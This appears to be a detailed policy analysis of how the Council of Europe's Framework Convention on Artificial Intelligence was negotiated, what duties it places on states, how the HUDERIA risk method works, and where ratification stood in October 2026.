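The objections to a detailed convention explain much of the Convention's final form. CAHAI thought it might be too early to write precise duties while the technology was still changing. It also worried that states might refuse to join a prescriptive treaty, or join it and not carry it out. If many states did join and comply, rigid rules could hold back research, including work that might save lives.

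One answer to these objections was a framework convention, which would leave details to later protocols. CAHAI's examples included the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine, although it does not have "framework" in its title. That convention set out general principles for medicine and research, and later protocols dealt with specific subjects such as human cloning.

CAHAI's study left open the choice between an ordinary convention and a framework convention, although Hoxtell writes that it made the case for a framework convention. CAHAI thought that negotiators could also write an ordinary convention and keep its duties from becoming too detailed, and its conclusions refer to "a convention or framework convention". It favoured a binding text with common principles for all sectors, alongside further texts, binding or not, for particular sectors. In the final paragraph,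 CAHAI is more cautious still and invites the ministers to let it work on a framework that "could include" a binding instrument.

CAHAI suggested that states consider a ban or moratorium where an AI system posed a significant risk to rights and existing law offered no adequate way to reduce it. Its examples included remote biometric recognition that could lead to mass surveillance, and covert manipulation of individuals. One argument for an international agreement was that a government that bans such a system alone may worry that its companies will lose business to foreign rivals. An agreement between states reduces that worry, and a treaty should reduce it more than a recommendation would, because each state has a stronger reason to expect the others to comply. But a treaty helps only if the states where the main rivals are based also join, and CAHAI warned that without wider international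 support even a treaty could leave countries with conflicting rules.

CAHAI also argued that a binding instrument would help to make the Council of Europe's work "unique among other international initiatives". This was probably a stronger motive than CAHAI's brief mention of it suggests, because another recommendation would have added little to the OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts. Few other organisations could offer a human rights treaty open to countries around the world.

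### From the study to a negotiating mandate

Elected politicians also pressed for a binding text. In October 2020, two months before CAHAI finished its study, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly adopted seven reports on AI. The Assembly is made up of members of national parliaments, who can advise the ministers but not instruct them. It asked the ministers to support a "legally binding instrument", possibly a convention, that would cover the whole life of an AI system, apply to everyone involved and include ways to ensure that states carried it out. This was more demanding than the treaty CAHAI went on to describe.

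CAHAI then consulted the public through a survey that opened on 30 March 2021. It was due to close on 29 April, though the ICO, the British data protection regulator, which responded, gives the closing date as 9 May in *Council of Europe, Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) multi-stakeholder consultation*. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group, counted 260 submissions. Its *AI policy, message delivered* (2021) reports that 234 came from organisations and institutions based in Europe. The rest came from other countries, including Kenya, Mexico and the United States.

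Hoxtell reports that most respondents favoured a binding instrument but disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly and how strong its monitoring and enforcement should be. A smaller number, particularly from business and the technical community, feared that rigid or uniform rules would stifle innovation or fall behind the technology. Some wanted to proceed step by step or sector by sector, and some thought that self-regulation could supplement or even replace binding rules. However, CAHAI's study had noted that some companies, including Microsoft and IBM, had called for regulation because they wanted more legal certainty.

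The consultation is weak evidence of demand for a treaty, because the respondents chose to take part and nine in ten were European. Campaigners had also organised, and ECNL (2021) published a guide with model survey answers. In its plan for the consultation, CAHAI described the purpose as helping to prepare the main elements of "a binding legal instrument", so the officials who designed the survey were already working towards one. The consultation was more useful as an early guide to the disagreements that negotiators would have to settle.

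In December 2021, as its mandate ended, CAHAI published a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework. Hoxtell describes it as CAHAI's key report and the source of the final Convention's building blocks. The Committee of Ministers then replaced CAHAI with the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), whose task was to negotiate and draft the treaty. As in CAHAI, member states could vote but observer states such as the United States could not. CAHAI left CAI to resolve how to deal with companies and how to monitor compliance.

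## What did governments give up to agree on the text?

The CAI held its first plenary meeting in April 2022 and settled the treaty's text in March 2024. In those two years, governments dropped a list of banned AI practices, a right to have a human review an AI system's decisions, and a rule that applied the treaty to companies as well as public bodies. They also exempted national security and much research. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom were all willing to sign the resulting text.

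Governments never published their negotiating positions, which is usual for Council of Europe treaties. Any account of who wanted what depends on the drafts, on leaks to journalists and above all on Hoxtell, who interviewed seven people in July and August 2025, more than a year after the talks ended. The interviewees were a government participant, two members of the CAI's bureau, a European Commission representative, an AI expert, and one person each from civil society and the private sector. The drafts are good evidence of what changed and when, but the evidence about motives is weaker, and some of it comes from a single interview.

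### Why the talks started slowly

The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiated on behalf of all 27 EU states. In 2022 the EU was still writing its AI Act, and the Commission wanted to avoid treaty rules that might conflict with it. It also hoped the treaty would adopt the Act's approach, under which riskier uses of AI face stricter rules. The Commission had no formal mandate to negotiate until the member states gave it one in November 2022. Until then, Hoxtell reports, its officials deliberately slowed the CAI's work, which caused friction with other delegations.

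Negotiations began in earnest only in spring 2023. The Commission had waited for its mandate but not for the AI Act to be finished, although its position on national security depended on how the debate over the Act ended. The late start left little time. *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI* (2023), a legal commentary, gave 15 November 2023 as the expected completion date. Negotiators missed that date by four months, but the tight schedule still made it hard for observers to comment properly on the drafts.

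### What each draft changed

The CAI's chair proposed the first version, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in June 2022. It is the most demanding of the five texts. It covered companies as well as public bodies and excluded only systems for national defence. The document is marked "restricted", and according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s Committee on AI advances its work on international instrument* (2022), it was still not publicly available when the CAI first discussed it that September.

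The zero draft defined an "artificial intelligence subject" as any person or organisation whose rights or interests are at stake in a decision that an AI system makes or substantially informs. Someone refused benefits on an algorithm's advice would have qualified. Such a person could expect access to records of the system's use, notice that AI had played a part, and a human review of the decision. Everyone would also have had a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system rather than a human. National law was to govern how people exercised these rights.

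The chair also proposed to ban some practices outright, including social scoring that decides who gets essential services and treats people unfairly as a result. Public authorities would also have been banned from using biometrics to identify people, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. Read literally, the biometrics ban would have covered a passport gate that matches a traveller's face to a photograph, so governments would probably have narrowed it regardless of who took part in the talks.

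The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the chair produced in January 2023, no longer contained the list of bans or the explicit right of access to records. Governments had held only a first exchange of views by then, so the later bargaining over companies cannot explain these losses. The revised draft still covered private actors and kept the right to human review and the right to know about an AI system. Global Partners Digital (2023), a campaign group that observed the talks, took the draft as a strong indication of the treaty's general direction, though that reading soon proved wrong.

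The biggest change came in July 2023, with the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It removed the "artificial intelligence subject", the right to human review, the words that applied the treaty to "public or private actors" and the mention of legal liability for harm. A new clause excluded most research and development. This draft still included the right to know that one is dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human.

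The chair and the Council of Europe's secretariat prepared the July draft after a first reading of the revised zero draft. They put an asterisk beside provisions that the committee had not yet discussed, including the articles on scope and on procedural safeguards. The chair was probably responding to what governments had said in the first reading, but governments had not yet agreed to the deletions. The new scope article no longer mentioned companies, which left open whether the convention would cover them.

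By December, after a second reading, governments still disagreed on parts of the text. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed rival options side by side for companies, research and national security, and put square brackets around wording still in dispute. It also replaced the July draft's definition of an AI system with one almost identical to the definition the OECD had adopted weeks earlier. Companies had asked for a definition in line with the OECD's.

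The final reading produced the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) in March. It omits an article on protecting whistleblowers that had appeared in brackets in the December draft. It also omits an article on preserving health and the environment, although the preamble encourages states to consider both. The table shows the changes to four of the provisions that mattered most to individuals.

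| Provision | June 2022 | January 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of an AI system's use | Right of access, under national law | Duty to record use and, where appropriate, tell the person | Similar duty | Similar duty, wording disputed | Similar duty, for systems that could "significantly affect" human rights |
| Human review of decisions | Right | Right | Dropped | Mentioned as important, but no right | Not mentioned |
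| Knowing that one is dealing with an AI system | Right | Right | Right, unless obvious | Duty to notify people, wording disputed | Duty to "seek to ensure" notification, as appropriate |
| Bans | Named practices banned | No named practices | Duty to create mechanisms for bans or similar measures | Same duty, not yet agreed | Duty to assess whether bans or similar measures are needed |

Other changes strengthened the text. The July draft covered accountability only for violations of human rights, whereas the final text covers adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The final text also requires states to give people an effective way to complain to a competent authority, which the July draft did not. The treaty also became easier to bring into force. The zero draft required six ratifications, including four by Council of Europe members, while the final text requires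 five, including three by members.

### Companies

Hoxtell describes the dispute over whether the treaty should cover companies as one of the most contentious. The Commission wanted companies covered unless a state opted out, while the United States wanted them excluded unless a state opted in. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position.

The Commission argued that AI can threaten people's rights whether a government or a company uses it, so a treaty covering only governments would achieve too little. Covering companies by default also suited the EU because the AI Act already applied to companies as well as governments.

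American negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, including work that companies do for public agencies. This was largely because Congress had not decided how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. Its 2023 executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. The administration would have needed powers that Congress had not given it if it had promised in a treaty to regulate private companies.

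The Council of Europe's December draft contained three options for how the treaty would cover private companies. The first applied the treaty to all activities, public or private, with AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The second applied it in full to public authorities and those acting for them, while each state took "appropriate steps" on private companies. The third covered everybody in principle but let states deal with the risks from companies "progressively".

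The final text is closest to the second option. States must apply the treaty to public authorities and their contractors. They must also address the risks from other companies, but can do so through either the treaty's own principles and obligations or "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell calls this an opt-in, while Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, calls it an opt-out. Neither label fits well, because states cannot ignore these companies altogether, as a true opt-in would have allowed, but do not have to apply the treaty's detailed duties to them.

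The United States got most of what it wanted, which Javadi attributes to the risk that it would otherwise leave the talks. But the Commission secured a requirement that each state declare how it will deal with companies. Hoxtell's claim that the EU's resistance also brought government contractors within the treaty is doubtful. The zero draft already included private bodies acting for public authorities, and by Hoxtell's own account the United States had few objections to this.

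Civil society groups criticized the compromise, arguing that most of the risks come from how companies design and use AI. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, warned that leaving companies out would send a dangerous signal.

Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica took part in the talks, as did the International Chamber of Commerce, but the companies said little. They realised early on that the treaty would contain general principles for governments to interpret. American companies expected no new rules from it, and European ones would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. Their attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after the release of the July 2023 draft, which dropped the reference to private actors. The timing suggests that they no longer saw much to worry about.

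### National security

On national security the two sides swapped places. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, and the EU did not.

Hoxtell gives two reasons for the American position. First, any state can apply to join the treaty, and a government that uses AI to repress people, such as China's, would have to accept limits on its security services to become a party. This argument comes from the civil society interviewee, so it is second-hand evidence of American thinking. The second reason, which the government participant also mentioned, was that states that respect human rights should not exempt themselves on national security grounds if the treaty was to become a global standard.

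The EU's position followed from the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act excluded military uses but did not expressly exclude national security. Member states objected that security and intelligence were their own responsibility under the EU's founding treaties, and the final Act excludes military, defence and national security purposes. The Commission never received a mandate to negotiate on national security in the CAI, so its officials could not have offered concessions on it even if they had agreed with the Americans.

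Each side kept out of the treaty what it could not regulate at home. The United States eventually accepted that the EU and other states would not change their position, and the final text does not require a party to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. It also excludes national defence entirely, as the zero draft had. The July draft did not exclude defence, but it allowed exceptions for defence and national security where existing law already permitted them.

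The security exemption became looser in the last round of talks. The first of four versions in the Council of Europe's December draft covered only "essential" security interests, and only "if" the activities were consistent with international law, including human rights law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". A security agency that broke the law would lose an exemption that applied only "if" it obeyed the law. It is less clear that the agency would lose an exemption granted "with the understanding that" it would obey.

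Hoxtell counts the reference to international law as a victory for civil society, which feared that governments would use national security to cover abuses. The victory was modest, given the firmer wording available in December. Campaigners had asked for much more. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) describes a letter that civil society participants sent to the CAI's chair and secretariat on 4 July 2023. Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital rights group, published their statement, which called for no exemption for national security or defence.

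### Research and development

The argument over research was quieter. Civil society groups wanted duties to apply from the earliest stages of an AI system's life, because otherwise companies and agencies could develop harmful systems without scrutiny. Some also wanted compulsory assessments of a system's effects on human rights and democracy at the design stage, especially for high-risk or public-sector systems. Most governments resisted because they feared that prescriptive rules would stifle innovation, and they argued that the risks to people's rights appear when somebody uses a system.

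The zero draft required states to ensure that "any research, design, development and application" of AI was compatible with the values of democratic societies. The July draft excluded research and development unless somebody tested or used the system in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A December proposal to bring research back within the treaty's scope failed. The final text excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", with a similar exception for testing that could cause such interference.

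Hoxtell presents the outcome as a compromise in which the treaty takes a life-cycle approach but leaves states flexibility over how to carry it out. That description is generous, because the final text adds an outright exclusion, absent from the zero draft, that lets a developer do much of the work on a new system before the treaty's duties apply to it. The exclusion has limits. Under a separate article, states should share information about significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including effects discovered during research.

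### Wide membership or strong duties

Precise and demanding rules would protect people better in the states that accepted them, but fewer states might join. According to Hoxtell, the Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France, Spain and Romania, preferred a treaty with wide membership to an ambitious one that few countries outside Europe would sign. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also wanted flexibility, especially in the rules for companies.

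The EU gave up little protection for its own people by accepting a vaguer treaty, because the AI Act would bind its member states whatever the treaty contained. EU officials also expected that a country that complied with the Act would meet its obligations under the treaty. People in the Council of Europe's other 19 member states lose more, because the AI Act does not apply there as domestic law and the treaty may be their countries' main international commitment on AI.

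Campaigners argued that without enforceable rights the treaty could become a declaration of principles. In a statement published by Digitale Gesellschaft, they asked the CAI to present established human rights as rights rather than rewrite them as principles. They also wanted independent oversight, explicit bans, and a rule that international human rights law would prevail over national discretion.

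Thomas Schneider, who chaired the CAI, replied to concerns of this kind that AI governance had to be binding yet flexible, built on shared values but letting each country fit the obligations into its own law. He has a point, because a strict text with few members would do nothing for people elsewhere. But flexibility helps only if the countries that asked for it ratify. All four non-EU governments that pressed for flexibility in the rules on companies have signed, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under President Trump. If that is right, the other governments weakened those rules partly to accommodate a country that will not be bound by them.

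Hoxtell credits civil society with two gains in this area: the duty in Article 16 to assess AI systems' effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and language in the explanatory report on environmental assessments. The first is somewhat doubtful, because the zero draft already contained the duty in a more demanding form. It required states to adopt a method for assessing risks and impacts, and it reserved an appendix for a model method. Campaigners may still have helped to keep the duty in the treaty.

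### Who was in the room

All 46 member states took part in the CAI's plenary meetings, along with the EU, eleven non-member states, other international organisations and 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry. The United States, a non-member, had far more influence than its lack of a vote would suggest. China, India and Russia were absent, and few countries from Africa, Asia or Latin America took part.

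The 68 non-state representatives could speak in plenary meetings, but they could not enter the drafting group, where governments worked out the wording. The group's documents were confidential, so a representative of a campaign network or a trade association could not show them to its members for comment. The CAI circulated drafts for comment but gave little time to respond, and civil society groups often had to repeat their written comments aloud in plenary to be sure governments had noted them.

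ECNL reports that in January 2023, before the main talks began, civil society observers urged the CAI to ensure meaningful participation, particularly for organisations that represent marginalised groups. The CAI's own terms of reference also called for meaningful participation by civil society, and in Hoxtell's view the closed drafting group went against them.

Javadi writes that governments excluded non-governmental organisations from the drafting group at Washington's request. Hoxtell, however, writes that the Commission at first favoured an open process but gave way after the United Kingdom and some EU states joined the United States in pressing for confidentiality. Hoxtell's account is probably more reliable because it draws on interviews with the Commission's representative and a civil society participant.

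Governments argued that the closed group would work faster and let delegations speak more frankly, especially since information about their positions had been leaking. Council of Europe rules also require every member state to agree before a body without observer status can be admitted. That rule probably kept some groups out of the talks altogether, but it does not explain why those already admitted could not join the drafting.

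Officials say that civil society's arguments still influenced their positions and changed some of the wording, particularly in the explanatory report. Hoxtell's source for this is the government participant, who had an interest in presenting the process as open. Outsiders can do little to check the claim without the drafting group's papers.

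## What must a country do once the convention binds it?

The Convention places duties on states. A company or a town council has to change what it does only if its government passes a law, issues guidance or takes some other step to carry out the treaty. The Convention is not yet in force, so no country has these duties.

According to the convention's explanatory report, reprinted in Rotenberg's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), each party checks whether its laws and institutions can protect human rights when somebody uses AI, and fills any gaps. These are the rights the party is already obliged to protect, since the drafters did not intend any provision to create new ones. Two parties with different human rights obligations may therefore owe people different things under the same article.

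### What the Convention covers and exempts

Article 3 limits the Convention to activities in an AI system's life cycle that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would cover a system that helps officials decide asylum claims, but normally not one that schedules lift repairs in a ministry.

The convention covers public authorities, including regional and municipal ones, and private bodies that act for them. A government therefore cannot avoid its obligations by hiring a company to run an AI system.

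The convention excludes national defence entirely because the Council of Europe's founding statute keeps defence out of the organisation's work. Other international law still applies to military AI.

The national security exemption differs in being optional. A party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to such activities, but it may choose to. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, so it can cover a contractor working for an intelligence agency, but not police who use the agency's face-recognition system to look for shoplifters. Ordinary law enforcement stays within the Convention's scope unless national security is at stake.

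These limits are sensible, but each government decides what its security interests are, and the Convention provides no outside body to check those decisions. Exempt activities should still comply with international human rights law. For members of the Council of Europe, this includes the European Convention on Human Rights, which has its own court.

The exemption for research and development covers an unreleased system unless testing it could interfere with people's rights. A laboratory that trains a model on invented records is exempt, but a police force that tries out an unreleased face-recognition system on passers-by is not.

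In part, the research exemption only postpones compliance. Under the explanatory report, a system should in principle comply once it becomes available, including in how its developers designed and built it. But the Convention does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether a system that a company uses only internally would count.

A federal country may also reserve the right to take on only those obligations that fit its constitutional division of powers. The Convention still applies to its central government. Where a provision falls under the jurisdiction of states or provinces that the constitution does not oblige to legislate, the federal government must inform them of the provision, recommend it and encourage them to act on it. Article 34 allows no other reservation.

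### Duties and principles

Most of the main articles begin with "Each Party shall", but the words that follow often loosen the duty. Article 12, for example, includes "as appropriate". Where an article says "seek to", a Party must try to achieve something but need not succeed. The table shows where such wording appears.

| Article | What each party must do | Wording that loosens the duty |
|---|---|---|
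| 4: Human rights | Take measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations | None |
| 5: Democracy and the rule of law | Take measures to protect democratic institutions and processes | Measures that "seek to" |
| 7: Dignity and autonomy | Take measures to respect both | None |
| 8: Transparency and oversight | Ensure that adequate requirements are in place | "Tailored to the specific contexts and risks" |
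| 9: Accountability | Ensure responsibility for adverse impacts | None |
| 10: Equality | Take measures on discrimination and inequality | "With a view to ensuring"; "aimed at" |
| 11: Privacy | Ensure protection of privacy and personal data | None |
| 12: Reliability | Promote reliable systems | "As appropriate" |
| 13: Safe innovation | Enable supervised testing environments | "Called upon"; "as appropriate" |
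| 14: Remedies | Provide remedies for human rights violations | "To the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" |
| 15(1): Safeguards | Ensure procedural guarantees | Only where a system "significantly impacts" rights |
| 15(2): Notice | Have people told that they are interacting with AI | "Seek to ensure"; "as appropriate for the context" |
| 16(1): Risk management | Take measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks | None, though testing is required only "where appropriate" |
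| 16(4): Bans | Assess the need for a ban, moratorium or other measure | Only for uses the party itself considers incompatible with rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| 24: Reporting | Report within two years of becoming a party, then periodically | None |
| 25: Information | Exchange information on significant effects | "As appropriate" |
| 26: Oversight | Establish or designate an independent oversight mechanism | None |

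Article 4 imposes an unqualified duty but lets a state choose how to meet it. The explanatory report calls this an obligation of result, meaning that the outcome must comply with the state's human rights obligations. Article 5 requires only that a state try to protect elections, judicial independence and public debate from threats. A government might respond to foreign interference with better cybersecurity, and to disinformation with some other measure. It could not use Article 5 as a new legal ground for censorship, because the Convention leaves existing protection of free expression intact.

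The seven principles in Articles 7 to 13 are deliberately broad, but some are more specific than others. The duty to respect human dignity is hard to translate into specific acts. The explanatory report states that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points", which is a fair aim but gives little basis for judging compliance. The transparency principle is more concrete and includes identifying AI-generated content, for example with labels or watermarks. The explanatory report also covers explaining why a system produced a result, as far as technically feasible, for example by listing the factors behind it.

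Accountability means somebody must answer for harm, which requires a way to trace a decision to the people or organisations responsible. The equality principle includes action on structural and historical inequalities as well as discrimination, within the limits of the state's existing obligations. The Convention relies mostly on parties' existing data protection law to protect privacy.

Article 13 of the Convention calls upon countries, but does not require them, to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out new systems under an authority's supervision. A country that never set one up would not be in breach.

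### Remedies, risks and bans

Under Article 14, a party must provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI. It must ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". They must also be able to complain to a competent authority.

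Each party decides for itself what "significantly" and "substantially" mean, consistent with its human rights obligations. A government could therefore limit these duties by setting a high threshold. Article 15 has a similar threshold for procedural guarantees. The article does not mention human review, but the explanatory report gives human review of a decision, before or after it takes effect, as an example of such a guarantee.

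Article 16 contains the Convention's most detailed duties. A party's measures must take account of the context in which people will use a system and how severe and likely its effects might be. They must include monitoring and documentation, and apply repeatedly over the system's life. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of people whose rights are at risk and require testing before first use and after significant changes.

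A government can organise this work in different ways, such as sorting uses of AI into risk categories by law, requiring each organisation to assess its own systems, or requiring detailed assessments only for certain kinds of system.

The provision on bans applies only when a government itself considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The government must then assess whether a moratorium, ban or other measure is needed, and it may choose something milder than a ban. A government that sees nothing wrong with real-time face recognition in public places has no duty under this provision to consider banning it. The explanatory report advises governments to ban a use only where the risk is unacceptable, and to review bans so that they can lift them if circumstances change.

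### What a country owes people when companies use AI

For companies that do not act for public authorities, each party chooses between applying the treaty's principles and obligations (Chapters II to VI, Articles 4 to 22) and taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies and can amend the declaration at any time.

Under Article 3(1)(b), each party "shall address risks and impacts" from companies whichever choice it makes. According to the explanatory report, a party must take measures, and acknowledging the risks is not enough. Hoxtell calls the choice an opt-in and goes too far by treating private-sector uses as excluded when judging how effective the treaty may be. Rotenberg, who heads a network of AI policy experts and human rights advocates and took part in the drafting, describes the treaty as covering both the public and private sectors.

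Hoxtell's reading is more accurate on the detailed duties. A party does not have to give a company's customers the information, complaint procedures and safeguards in Articles 14 and 15 if it chooses other measures, which can be administrative or even voluntary. A government would break the treaty if it did nothing about companies, but negotiating a voluntary code with them might be enough to comply.

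Overheid.nl lists declarations from three of the 21 signatories. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine said it would take other appropriate measures but did not specify any. The EU declared that it would implement its AI Act to apply the chapters to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union, and added that other EU laws might contribute. The remaining signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, can wait until they ratify to make a declaration.

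The EU formally made the same choice as Norway, but its declaration specifies which law companies must follow. The AI Act puts most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk, while the Convention's principles have no such category. If a company's system harms someone's rights but is not classed as high-risk, it is unclear how far the Act alone would fulfil the EU's promise, a difficulty that Norway's declaration avoids.

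### A welfare office and a bank

Suppose a town's welfare office uses an AI system to score benefit claimants for fraud risk. The system gives one woman a high score, and the office stops her payments while it investigates. Her country has ratified the Convention, which is now in force.

The office is a public authority, so the Convention applies whatever the country has declared about companies, and would still apply if a contractor ran the system. None of the exemptions applies, since catching benefit fraud is ordinary administration and the system is already in use. Even a trial on real claimants could fall within the Convention, because a wrong score might interfere with their rights.

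The state's duties begin before the woman applies. Under its risk management measures, somebody should consider whether the system might wrongly flag some groups more often than others, how badly a mistaken suspension would hurt a family, and whether the office should test the system before using it. The office would also have to follow rules on discrimination and personal data, and somebody would have to keep monitoring the results.

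When a government office uses an AI system to stop a woman's benefit payments, the state must decide whether the system could significantly affect her human rights. If she depends on the money for food and rent, that would be hard to deny. If so, the state must ensure that she has enough information to challenge the decision, can complain to a competent authority, and has effective procedural guarantees. If the suspension violates her human rights, she must have a remedy.

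The claimant might still have trouble finding out that the system had scored her. The duty to notify in Article 15(2) covers people who interact with an AI system, for example by typing questions into a chatbot on the office's website. If she fills in an ordinary form while software scores her in the background, she is probably not interacting with it. She would have to rely on Article 14, which requires the state to give affected people information only "where appropriate and applicable".

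If a caseworker made the final decision, the office could also argue that the score did not "substantially inform" it. Whether this argument works depends on how her country defines the phrase. If the office made a mistake that did not violate her human rights, the Convention's duty to provide a remedy would not apply, although national welfare law might help her.

Suppose a private bank uses a similar system to score her for a loan and turns her down. The explanatory report lists decisions on creditworthiness and welfare benefits as uses that may cause harm. But the bank does not act for a public authority, so the state's obligations to her depend on its declaration.

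If Norway ratified on the terms of its declaration, it would have to apply the same articles to the bank as to the welfare office. She could expect a way to complain and enough information to contest the bank's refusal to lend to her, but only if the system could significantly affect her human rights. That condition is harder to meet in her case because nobody has a general human right to a loan. She would have a stronger case if the system had discriminated against her or misused her personal data.

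In the EU, she would look mainly to the AI Act, which lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, though the EU has delayed the duties for such systems. In Ukraine, she would have to find out which "other appropriate measures" the government had taken. These might be a strict banking law or a voluntary code that gave her no right to an explanation. The Convention would require Ukraine to address the risk and report on what it had done, but it would not guarantee her the procedure it guarantees a welfare claimant.

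If the bank handled loans on the government's behalf, the state would again have to apply the Convention in full. Parties can amend their declarations, so Norway could later switch to other measures, or Ukraine could adopt the full set of duties.

### HUDERIA

Article 16 requires risk management but does not provide a ready-made method. The Council of Europe developed one, HUDERIA, with the Alan Turing Institute. It was presented on 2 December 2024 (Wahl, 2025, *Council of Europe Publishes Aid for AI Impact Assessments*). HUDERIA has two parts, a general methodology and a set of practical materials called the COBRA model (Context-Based Risk Analysis) (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA*). The Council of Europe published both parts together in April 2026.

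BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* describes four components, which the welfare office could use as follows.

1. Analyse the context. The office would record what the system does, where its data come from and who might suffer from an error. It would use this to identify possible risks and decide whether AI was suitable for the task at all.
2. Consult the people affected. Claimants and welfare advisers might know, for example, that irregular working hours make honest people's records look suspicious.
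3. Assess the risks and impacts. The office would estimate how serious each harm could be, how many people it could affect and how likely it was, and then decide which to deal with first.
4. Plan the response. It might require a caseworker to check every high score before stopping payments, or abandon the system.

The office would repeat the process as the system or its surroundings changed. The OECD's online catalogue of AI policies describes regular review as part of the method.

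HUDERIA is voluntary for governments and companies, and countries that have not signed the Convention can use it too. ICTlogy notes that parties may adopt all of it, adapt parts of it or use something else, but must still meet the Convention's own requirements for risk management. A party that had no measures to identify and reduce risks would break the treaty.

Hoxtell reports that Council of Europe members and observers have tried HUDERIA, and that a training session in June 2025 drew 100 participants from 30 countries. This is evidence of interest, but not that an assessment has changed or stopped a system. Hoxtell also warns that countries may apply the method differently because it is flexible, and that funding for further training was uncertain.

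### Who checks

Each party must have at least one domestic body that oversees compliance. It can create a new one or give the job to an existing institution, such as a data protection authority. The body must be independent and impartial, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Under the explanatory report, it can be part of a government department if it is sufficiently independent of those it oversees. A small country may find even this expensive, and Hoxtell expects some larger ones to do the minimum.

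The Conference of the Parties will bring together representatives of all the countries and organisations bound by the treaty. Each party must report to the Conference on how it has dealt with AI in public authorities and companies. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the Convention and help to settle disputes. Its recommendations will not be binding, but according to the explanatory report, parties are expected to consider them in good faith.

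The Conference can also propose amendments. These need the approval of the Committee of Ministers and acceptance by every party, so a single government could block one.

How often the Conference will meet is uncertain. Article 23 requires the Council of Europe's secretary general to convene it "whenever necessary" and whenever a majority of parties or the Committee of Ministers requests it. The explanatory report is narrower, allowing a meeting only after such a request. The treaty's wording should prevail, since the report is not authoritative.

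The Conference must adopt its rules by consensus within a year of the Convention's entry into force. Hoxtell argues that the first countries to ratify will have unusual influence, because they will help decide how much each party must disclose and how far civil society can take part. Detailed public reports would give critics evidence against a government that did little, but they might also discourage other governments from joining.

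Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the Conference as neither a court nor a sanctioning authority, but suggests it could develop shared expectations over time. The AI treaty has no court of its own and no penalties, and it gives individuals no way to complain to an international body. The welfare claimant could complain to an authority in her own country and, if that country belonged to the Council of Europe, she might eventually bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights. But she would have to show a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights, not just a breach of the AI treaty. A government can also leave the AI treaty with a little over three months' notice.

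### Does abstract wording make the duties weak?

A treaty written in general terms can still be demanding, as a comparison with the EU's AI Act suggests. A system on the Act's list of high-risk uses can be left out of the high-risk class if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". Companies can argue over what these terms mean. The Convention has no risk classes, so its general duties cover any AI system within its scope that could interfere with rights. Courts could also use the Convention's principles to develop existing human rights law, which would make those principles more exact over time.

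The argument works fairly well for Articles 4 and 9, which apply without a severity threshold. It works less well for Articles 14 and 15, the ones most useful to the welfare claimant, because their terms "significantly" and "substantially" raise the same kind of dispute as the exceptions in the AI Act. Regulators and courts can settle disputes over the Act, while each party to the Convention defines the terms for itself. The Act also keeps a listed system in the high-risk class if it profiles individuals, so the welfare office and the bank could not easily use the Act's exceptions.

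Courts could plausibly help, particularly in Europe. Hoxtell expects national judges to use the Convention as a benchmark and suggests that the European Court of Human Rights could consult the explanatory report. But that court has no jurisdiction over Canada, Japan or the United States. If these countries ratified, their own governments and courts would largely determine what the broad duties mean. The abstract wording may therefore support strong measures by a willing government or an active court, but it could also let a reluctant government comply formally with little effort.

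The Convention rates close to the 1985 ozone convention on the three scales, high on obligation and low on precision and delegation. Several of its binding duties are conditional or require only an effort, and the clearest breaches would be procedural, such as having no oversight body or missing the two-year deadline for a report. The Convention rates only slightly higher on delegation than the OECD Recommendation because the Conference cannot impose an interpretation.

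## Is the convention in force?

The Convention is not in force. On 23 October 2026 its page in the Dutch government's treaty database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, one ratification (the European Union's) and no date of entry into force. The Convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. Even if all four arrived by the end of October 2026, it could not enter into force before 1 February 2027.

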